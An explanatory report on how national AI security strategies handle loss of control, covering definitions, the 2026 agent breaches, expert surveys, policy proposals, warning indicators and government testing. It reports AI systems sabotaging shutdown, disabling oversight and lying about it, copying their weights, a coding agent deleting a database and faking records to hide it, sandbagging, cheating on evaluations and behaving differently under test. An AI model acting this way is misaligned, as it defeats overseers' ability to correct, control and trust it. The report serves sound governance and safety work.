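# National AI security strategies and loss of control: what they contain, what governments have promised, and how the promises can be checked

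## What are a national AI security strategy and loss of control?

A national AI security strategy is a government's plan for the dangers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to the country. These dangers include cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

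Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried that machines could escape human control, and security services now raise the same concern. On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, spoke in his annual threat update of the possibility that autonomous AI systems could evade human oversight. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, he said that he was not forecasting film plots, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". A plan for loss of control prepares a state for something that has never happened and whose likelihood experts widely disagree about.

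### The strategy and its neighbours

A national AI security strategy is different from a national AI strategy, which is mainly about growth and adoption, or about getting ahead of a rival. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives examples of the latter from China and the US. American intelligence agencies see a coordinated Chinese effort to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for his department. In plans like these, the main danger is falling behind. A government can want both to lead in AI and to keep control of it, but these aims conflict because competition gives whoever deploys an AI system a reason to skimp on safeguards that take money or time.

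A law sets out what other people must do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control. A duty to report does not by itself settle who in government reads the report, who decides how serious the incident is, or what that person may then order. Those are questions for a strategy, which may use laws to put its answers into effect.

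A developer's own safety policy is narrower than a national strategy. Google DeepMind, for example, has promised to assess whether its models have capabilities that could undermine human control. That promise covers only the company's own models, and the company can rewrite it. The company also cannot direct how a hospital or grid operator responds if a model escapes human control.

Most countries have no single document called a national AI security strategy, so readers have to piece the plan together from several sources. For the United Kingdom, these are McCallum's speech, the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), a Central AI Risk Function inside the science ministry, a government-commissioned study of emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND, and a letter from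 AISI of November 2026. The country had no AI-specific statute when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported that American lawmakers were attacking their administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August 2026. When a strategy is scattered, a promise missing from one document may appear in another, and a task that spans two ministries can end up belonging to neither.

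### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control strictly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that, read literally, the Code's definition already covers a model that cheats on a test. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) acknowledges that no definition is generally agreed, adopts the stricter one, and treats its two cases separately. A government needs a response plan for cases where regaining control is extremely costly, but no response will help where it is impossible, so the only useful work there is prevention.

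A loss-of-control incident is a milder event in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits, whether or not people soon regain control. Almost all cases so far have been incidents of this kind.

Control can be lost in two ways. In the passive way, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, because they trust the systems too much, or because competitors are automating the same work. There is modest evidence for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. These findings show the same habit of relying on AI, but on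 a far smaller scale than a state that can no longer run its own institutions without it.

On the active route, the system itself undermines oversight by hiding what it is doing, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. This can end in loss of control only if the system has the necessary capabilities, has a propensity to use them in this way, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the access to do harm. The propensity could come from misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intend. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and in one study a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The report judged in February 2026 that such behaviour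 remained rudimentary, and that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

Researchers have studied the active route far more than the passive one. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only active scenarios, as does the main independent review of the experimental evidence, discussed below. A government that relies on these assessments will know much less about the passive route than about the active one.

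Deliberate misuse differs from both. A criminal who has a chatbot write malicious code is in control of the chatbot, and the problem is what he uses it for. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately sets a system loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a human decision to release a highly autonomous system among the ways control could be lost, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some people might do this out of malice or attachment to the system. The sensible test is who can stop the system afterwards. The case is misuse if the user can and loss of control if nobody can, whatever the original intentions.

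### From a nuisance to a national emergency

Stix and colleagues divided loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then rated each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the ratings to define the three degrees.

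Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can stop, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports can barely operate, and the system resists removal even after people take machines offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a Deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control.

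Stix and colleagues separate Deviation from the other categories by economic loss, with the line at about $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Governments need a line like this to avoid counting either too much or too little as loss of control. Officials who are warned about every misbehaving agent will come to treat the whole subject as speculation, but if only extinction counts, they have no reason to act while a crisis is still small enough to stop. Events below the line are still worth recording, since some may be early signs of worse ones.

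Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage for both axes, so their graph cannot distinguish a severe but short event from a mild one that lasts longer. The scale also has no obvious place for a future in which humanity survives but never regains control, which Gruetzemacher includes under "impossible". The most awkward problem for a government is that a dollar threshold is good for sorting scenarios in advance but poor for detecting a loss of control, because it measures harm only after it has occurred. A system that has escaped but so far damaged nothing scores close to zero. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a creeping problem, in which the moment of loss may be hard to identify.

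### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the case for planning rested mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Then AI systems began to break into the computers of organisations that were not involved in the testing.

The largest case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked the company between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.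 METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

At the end of July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In June, an AI system had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the problem has affected a public service as well as private firms.

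None of these incidents was loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI could still contain its agents once it had traced the attack, and nothing suggests that regaining control was close to impossible in any of the cases. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, so the breaches are rather weak evidence of what the same models would do at office work. Even so, the worrying behaviour had outside victims by August, which makes it harder to attribute to artificial experiments, as was still reasonable in February.

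Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in, but that Washington had made almost no substantive response as of mid-September. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said that he had none and that he worried about not winning.

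### How far experts disagree

Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others find this implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

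Surveys give a rough idea of the range of views. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans lose control*, reported that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Tkeshelashvili adds, in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that over half of the respondents put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The sample is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. But respondents answered between late April and mid-July, according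 to Cybersecurity Dive, so the news from Hugging Face can hardly have influenced them.

AI specialists are also uneasy. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, who gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The survey covered AI risks of all kinds, so its results are not an estimate of loss of control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Such numbers may vary partly because forecasters classify risks differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that some forecasters see AI as involved in nearly every path to catastrophe, while others treat the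 main non-AI paths as separate risks, so the two groups attribute very different shares of the total risk to AI.

People disagree just as much about timing. Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology expected AI roughly as general as human intelligence within a few years. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of out-of-control models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a bounded loss of control on the Apollo scale. Sanger and Volz note that many computer scientists regard such warnings as exaggerated.

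The experiments do not settle the matter. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system might need to escape control. They assessed whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. Studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new machines, had conflicting results. The verdict on situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, was weakly negative, because a model may only be repeating facts from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, states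 that leading models are starting to show it reliably, so specialists disagree about present systems as well as future ones.

Uuk and colleagues looked only at models available up to mid-2025, so their conclusion does not cover the later systems behind the summer's breaches. They also suspect that better evidence about the most dangerous properties may never come, because no responsible laboratory would run a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape.

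## What should the strategy contain, and does loss of control need its own part?

No law fixes what a national strategy has to contain. After the Bush administration published seven strategies on terrorism and homeland security between July 2002 and February 2003, a congressional subcommittee asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), what makes such a document effective. GAO answered in *Combating Terrorism* (Yim, 2004) that a good strategy has a stated purpose and scope, a definition of the problem with a risk assessment, goals with measures of performance, resources, a division of roles, and a link to other plans and to the people who must carry them out.

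GAO's staff drew this list from statutes, management literature, national commission reports and their own judgement, and Yim called it a first effort. They did not compare successful strategies with failed ones, so the list has not been shown to make a strategy succeed. It is still useful for finding gaps. None of the seven strategies dealt fully with resources or implementation, and three, including the National Security Strategy, did not discuss resources at all.

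### The GAO list applied to loss of control

Officials need to choose a definition of loss of control early because it determines what the strategy covers. The strict definition excludes the July attack on Hugging Face, while the EU's broader one may include even minor misbehaviour. Officials also have to decide whether to include the passive route to loss of control. Yim wanted a strategy to record who took part in writing it. That record would be especially useful to readers here because most of the technical expertise is in the companies that the strategy would constrain.

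Yim asked for a risk assessment that analyzes threats to critical assets and those assets' weaknesses, and that is frank about what the data cannot show. For an electricity company that lets AI agents adjust its network, the assessors would establish which controls the agents can reach, whether staff could run the network without the agents, and how fast someone could withdraw the agents' access. None of this requires a probability for loss of control, and nobody has a reliable one. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak for governments to rely on probabilistic risk assessment alone.

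All seven terrorism strategies had goals, but they generally lacked priorities, milestones and performance measures. A goal such as "improve readiness for AI incidents" would have the same fault. A measurable goal would be that a duty officer can reach a named engineer at every frontier developer within an hour, day or night, with unannounced checks twice a year. The checklist in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how countries govern AI, falls between these two examples in specificity. It includes emergency plans that cover AI, coordination between agencies, and exercises with AI scenarios. Researchers can look for all of these in public documents, but a country can meet the exercise criterion even if its exercise went badly.

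Loss of control is harder to budget for than most dangers because the response may itself do serious damage. Gruetzemacher warns that cutting off networks or power to contain an AI system could cause catastrophic harm. A budget therefore has to cover supplies of food, medicine and electricity during a shutdown, as well as the salaries of people who test models. He adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it.

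Suppose a hospital reports at two in the morning that software agents, apparently from a developer abroad, are spreading through its network. The cyber agency, the AI testers, the health ministry and the foreign ministry all have some claim to the case, so the strategy should name the one that decides until a more senior person takes over. Unclear leadership is a familiar weakness in planning for rare emergencies. GAO later applied its six characteristics to the American plan for pandemic influenza and called for clearer federal leadership roles in the report's title, as given in Domestic Preparedness' *Government Accountability Office (GAO) Influenza Pandemic*.

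Links to other plans can fail in ways specific to AI. For example, the same hospital's cyber plan may rely on defensive tools that run on the model that has escaped. However, a link missing from one document may still exist elsewhere in the government's plans. Yim noted that two presidential directives of December 2003 supplied some of the priorities, milestones and responsibilities that the terrorism strategies had lacked.

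### What the published proposals cover

Several American organisations have proposed what a strategy for AI should contain. The oldest plan compared here is *Defense in Depth* (2024), which the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department after talking to more than 200 people. VentureBeat reported that it focused on two dangers, weaponisation and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) advised the White House on its forthcoming AI Action Plan in a 2025 letter, *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) suggested how to fill the gaps in the published Action Plan. Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

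Two more proposals followed in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model the company judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking skills. Mahmood (2026) wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's aim of AI dominance. Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Several of the proposals give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing frontier AI.

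| Proposal | What it covers | Place of loss of control | What it omits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, as reported by VentureBeat | Five lines of effort: interim safeguards and an AI observatory; readiness for incidents; safety research; a regulator and liability law; international safeguards and the supply chain | One of the two main dangers, with a warning framework and a contingency plan | Some details of its frameworks, until the government puts them into effect |
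| IST | Six objectives: energy; protection of technology; talent; leadership with safety; an advantage in all domains; artificial general intelligence | Concern about "diminished human oversight", and about control of AI as general as human intelligence | A plan for responding to incidents |
| Egan and colleagues | Three capacities: situational awareness; policy agility; incident response | The introduction lists it among the dangers | None of the nine recommendations names it |
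| Mahmood | Four pillars: situational awareness; American leadership; denying AI to adversaries; emerging threats | Only a growing potential for "large-scale malfunction" | Crisis plans for anything except cyberattacks and bioweapons |
| Rosen and Covino | Ten recommendations on securing models, automating defence, tracking risks and building government capacity | CAISI would test for it, and seek access to models that companies use only internally | Who could order containment, and how |

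Nearly everyone here wants the government to know more about what AI can do, even though their politics differ quite a lot. Mahmood, for example, urges the government to reject "safetyism" and "doomerism" but also asks for independent testing and real-time awareness of capabilities.

The proposals contain less detail on how a government should respond once it knows about a loss of control. Egan and colleagues recommend contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and reviews after incidents. All three would help if officials chose loss of control as a scenario, but the recommendations don't require them to. Mahmood includes malfunction in his account of the problem, but his plans are for cyber and biological crises. Both involve a human attacker, which perhaps makes them easier to fit into existing security work.

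Rosen and Covino come closest to a working mechanism. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to develop indicators tied to agreed responses. They also propose a reserve corps of experts with security clearance, and a council that could call on them once an incident passed a set level of severity. But their example responses are stronger export controls and more investment in automated cyber defence, which make sense as reactions to a rival's progress but would be of little use against a system already out of control. The council would also assess plans without having the power to carry them out. Gladstone's 2024 plan, which included a warning framework and a contingency plan, was more complete in this respect than most later plans.

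### Three tasks: anticipate, prepare and defend

The measures in these proposals fall under three tasks. Anticipating means testing, monitoring and warning, which Egan and colleagues call situational awareness. Preparing means having the plans, people and legal powers ready for an emergency. Defending means acting beforehand to make loss of control less likely, or less harmful if it happens.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, written for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) divided the work similarly. They wanted governments to assess threats, create countermeasures and fund preparedness, meaning measures to help society cope with new dangers. Here, their countermeasures and much of their preparedness count as defence. Policy agility, the remaining capacity on Egan and colleagues' list, is a way to keep all the work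 up to date and mainly affects how a government sets its deadlines.

A government has to do all three tasks because any of them can fail. A system that hides its behaviour may give no warning, so Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. If no response can work, only defences built earlier will help. Those defences have to keep up with better models, so someone has to keep monitoring what the models can do.

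### The case for a separate part

A government could do all this under its existing headings of cybersecurity and civil emergencies. Those who want a separate part for loss of control argue that it could unfold quickly, that the system might resist attempts to stop it, and that no one is clearly responsible for dealing with it.

Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental cases, such as trading agents that drain a market before anyone can intervene, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock exchanges. Someone has to design, install and authorise these in advance. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a slower process, in which control would slip away "gradually, and then suddenly" and probably not overnight. Both views can be right if the fast stage comes last. A government would then have time to act,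 but could use it only if someone were responsible for noticing the gradual loss.

Governments usually write safety rules after accidents, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, argues that loss of control may not allow a second attempt. Even if it does, improvising a response is slow. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how American officials showed interest in tighter restrictions after the Mythos announcement and then met resistance from figures aligned with Silicon Valley. The pair expect future AI risks to be even harder to handle case by case.

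One argument for giving loss of control its own part is that an AI system, unlike a flood, might adapt to get around the response. Gruetzemacher describes systems that leave dormant copies on scattered devices, talk people out of removing them, or start up again once the authorities relax. If responders restore the network too soon, they have to start over. Human hackers also adapt and hide, and cyber teams have long experience of them, but a plan against hackers assumes that the authorities can arrest or deter the person or state behind the attack. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Under a loss-of-control plan, officials would ask every developer on the first day whether the agents were theirs.

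This argument does not apply to the accidental cases, which, according to Gruetzemacher, stop when people break the links between the systems involved. There is also little evidence that current models could survive a determined effort to remove them.

The ownership argument seems the strongest of the three because it holds whatever one believes about future AI. Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to give one or more institutions the lead in evaluating threats, and they listed a misaligned model beyond control separately from misuse by hostile people. Later proposals disagree on who should lead. Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, alongside a working group under the White House's science office and the National Security Council. Rosen and Covino would collect information on AI risk in the intelligence director's office, which already handles classified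 material, and have CAISI supply what it learns from industry. Either arrangement could work, but until someone chooses one, an official who learns of a problem has several places to report it.

The institutes that understand AI best cannot compel a company to grant access or to act, and the ministries and police forces that can compel people generally know much less about the technology. The institutes therefore need developers to cooperate. *Signals in the Noise* credits Britain's AISI with winning enough trust from developers to test models before release, which it says no other independent body has managed.

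Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records two parliamentary questions put to the British government on 20 February 2026. The first was to the Cabinet Office, on whether loss of control would enter the National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies for which the country plans. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk. The second was to the science ministry, on who coordinated preparedness across government, and the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to AISI's research. The register and the research therefore belong to different departments, and an emergency plan would have to join them.

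The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report in September 2025, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, on AI security incidents in general, including damage to infrastructure and malicious misuse. It then published a paper specifically on loss of control, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, which Longterm Wiki's *AI* dates to 3 February 2026. Gruetzemacher describes this paper as an examination of the gaps in how the UK government governs the risk. The decision to publish a separate paper suggests that the centre's researchers did not think a general incident plan would be enough.

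A related paper from the centre, by Whittlestone and Hobbs, gives three conditions for loss of control: misalignment, corrigibility (whether people can correct the system) and empowerment (roughly, how much the system can do). A strategy could base its risk assessment on these. Officials at the electricity company's regulator can do little about misalignment, but they can check whether staff can override the agents, and they can limit what the agents can access.

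### The case against

Many experts doubt that loss of control will ever happen, and governments cannot plan for every disaster that is in doubt. Uuk and colleagues reply that a government doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely, as long as it thinks the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained attention. Zelikow and colleagues took no position on when AI might match human abilities, or how dangerous it would then be, but still wanted governments to be able to evaluate the risk for themselves. Egan and colleagues add that defences take time to develop, so a government that waits for proof may start too late.

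These replies justify cheap and reversible steps, such as naming a lead official, agreeing on indicators and running an exercise. They don't justify rebuilding the power grid to guard against a danger that may never arrive, unless the work also protects against storms and sabotage. Uuk and colleagues see a benefit that sceptics might accept, which is that clearer concepts and better measurement reduce the risk of overreaction as well as of inaction. A government with no plan may well overreact when it first becomes alarmed.

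Another complaint is that future dangers draw attention away from present ones, such as fraud, disinformation and AI systems that make bad decisions about people's lives. The money involved is modest. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would also pay for its work on cyber and biological risks. Much of the practical work also helps with present harms. For example, a log of what an AI agent did helps to investigate a wrongly refused benefit as well as an escape. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, because governments employ few officials who understand frontier AI, and time they spend on loss of control is not available for other work. A reserve corps would ease this shortage in an emergency without tying up experts in ordinary times, but someone still has to do the daily monitoring, so the complaint is partly right.

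A country without frontier developers can still prepare for loss of control. It cannot inspect models before their release or switch them off in another country's data centres, and *Signals in the Noise* points out that even national AI institutes have trouble with problems that cross borders. But the harm can reach it, as the Medicare incident in Australia showed. It controls its own power stations, networks and data centres, which are on Gruetzemacher's list of what an AI system would need to survive. It can also decide how much authority its hospitals and ministries give to AI agents, and keep people trained to work without those agents.

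Warning is the hard part for these countries, because they will depend largely on what others choose to tell them. Zelikow and colleagues proposed an inner coalition on AI defence with wider circles of countries around it. A small state might reasonably make joining one of these circles its main aim abroad. Its own plan would then be shorter than the American one and cover mostly defence and preparation.

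The strongest objection to giving loss of control its own part is that it overlaps with existing plans. Gruetzemacher's own steps of detection, verification, response and recovery closely follow the standard American guide to cyber incidents. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) goes further and criticises plans for single threats in general, including those for loss of control. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The paper argues that a government can work out what it can do in a crisis much more easily than it can rank the crises. It cites with approval Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests the government's ability to respond across departments.

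A detailed script for one kind of rogue AI would probably repeat the mistake made with influenza. But planners still need to test general capabilities against a loss-of-control scenario, or they will not learn what they lack. For example, nobody may have the authority to make a data centre stop running a model, no team may know how to confirm that every copy has gone, or the emergency services' fallback systems may rely on the same AI. Uuk and colleagues also want governments to analyse loss of control separately from misuse.

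The loss-of-control part of a strategy can be a short section that relies on existing arrangements for public warnings, medical care and repairs, and adds only what they lack. It does not require a separate ministry or a second set of emergency services. Officials can find the gaps by testing their existing plans against a loss-of-control scenario. The new section should cover any gaps they find, and if there are none, they can leave it out.

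## How can a government see a loss of control coming?

To see a loss of control coming, officials have to choose the signs to watch for, secure the information that would reveal them, judge what it means, and tell someone who has the power to act. If one of these tasks fails, the others are of little use. In the attack on Hugging Face, the information was missing. OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents when it became public, so even a ministry with a perfect list of warning signs would have learned of it from the news.

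### Choosing the signs

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed a list of warning indicators, which are observable signs, agreed in advance, that loss of control has become more likely or has begun. They wrote the paper for IST after four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. IST had also run two crisis exercises, which convinced its staff that policymakers poorly understood what loss of control would involve.

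The indications and warning method comes from American intelligence work after the Second World War, when analysts wanted to spot missile launches and military build-ups before an attack. An indicator is something that would matter if it happened, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Field hospitals moving towards a border would be an indicator of invasion, and a satellite photograph of them would be an indication. Analysts choose the indicators beforehand, when nobody has a reason to explain them away, and can plan a response to each.

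Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI:

| Indicator | What the system does | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent records of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploits susceptible people, or works with other AI systems, to gain access | Behaviour that changes with the target |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
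| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, disabled shutdown scripts |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains computing power, permissions or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that it learned in training | Good results in training, harm in new situations |
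| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses safe behaviour while in use | Declining truthfulness, unlogged changes to the model |

All seven have been observed, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, though the evidence is uneven. The coding agent that wiped a company's database then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. In the first trials of an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model. A much weaker example, listed as goal misgeneralisation, is a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so a government that treated every such flaw as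 a warning would soon stop paying attention.

The list also covers only what AI systems do, so it has no indicator for the passive route, in which people stop overseeing systems that behave as intended. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a Canadian workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios*, suggests thresholds that could fill this gap, such as the percentage of tasks in a critical field that AI performs. A health ministry could count how many hospital decisions AI systems make and how often staff overrule them.

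### Turning signs into a warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade the overall danger from level 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator. Level 3 covers repeated incidents that follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

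The scale does not make clear whether all the conditions for a level have to hold or only some of them. The database case was isolated and people contained it quickly, which suggests level 2. But it also did measurable harm, the agent hid what it had done, and IST itself links the case to deception, self-preservation and scheming, which suggests level 4. Officials who adopted the scale would have to settle this first. They would also need to add a rule for lowering the level, because the scale has none.

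Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level applies today. They admit that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed, that systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, and that people may then be too slow to prevent harm after detecting a problem. They want continuous monitoring of models in use, because one-off tests will not be enough for the next generation of models.

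They do not say which public body should do the monitoring. Most of the evidence in the table's last column would be in developers' logs, and some would be held by cloud providers and the businesses that use AI agents. A government body could collect and compare this evidence, but would rarely be the first to see it.

### What government tests can show

Testing is the only source of information that a government can produce itself. Britain's AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, explains how the institute tests for capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. Its researchers break each capability into smaller skills, then build tasks that test those skills on simulated websites and networks. To replicate itself, for example, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto the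 new machines, and keep its access to them. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing.

Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Over roughly the same period, the best models' completion rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. AISI also found that models could sometimes sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when a prompt told them to. At the time of the report, it had no evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging or trying to replicate.

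The 60% is an average success rate, not the chance that a model could escape. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models on RepliBench, its benchmark of replication skills, were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early steps, 30% at the third and 20% at the fourth would average close to 60%, but would get through all four less than 5% of the time. If it could make 20 independent attempts without anyone noticing the failures, its chance of getting through all four at least once would be about 63%. Officials can therefore learn little from the test score unless they also know how many attempts a model would get.

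The environments were also simpler than the real internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself or that it would try. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are not direct evidence about the models behind the breaches of 2026.

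Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test may appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI also found that the usual caps on computing power during a test affect how capable a model appears, so a low score may partly reflect the cap.

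A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an agent it had placed in a sealed test environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and part of the institute's research timeline. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model has little reason to fake misbehaviour.

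Bad results became more common during 2026. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. During another cyber test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. A government can evidently cause an incident while testing for loss of control, so its test environments need the same scrutiny as a developer's.

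### Models that only the developer can see

Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to watch, because no customers, independent researchers or rivals are using them who might notice odd behaviour and talk about it. Only the company's staff see such a model, and they may be using it to build its successor. The model may also have access to the developer's code, computing power and model weights, which a system would need to escape or to weaken the company's security.

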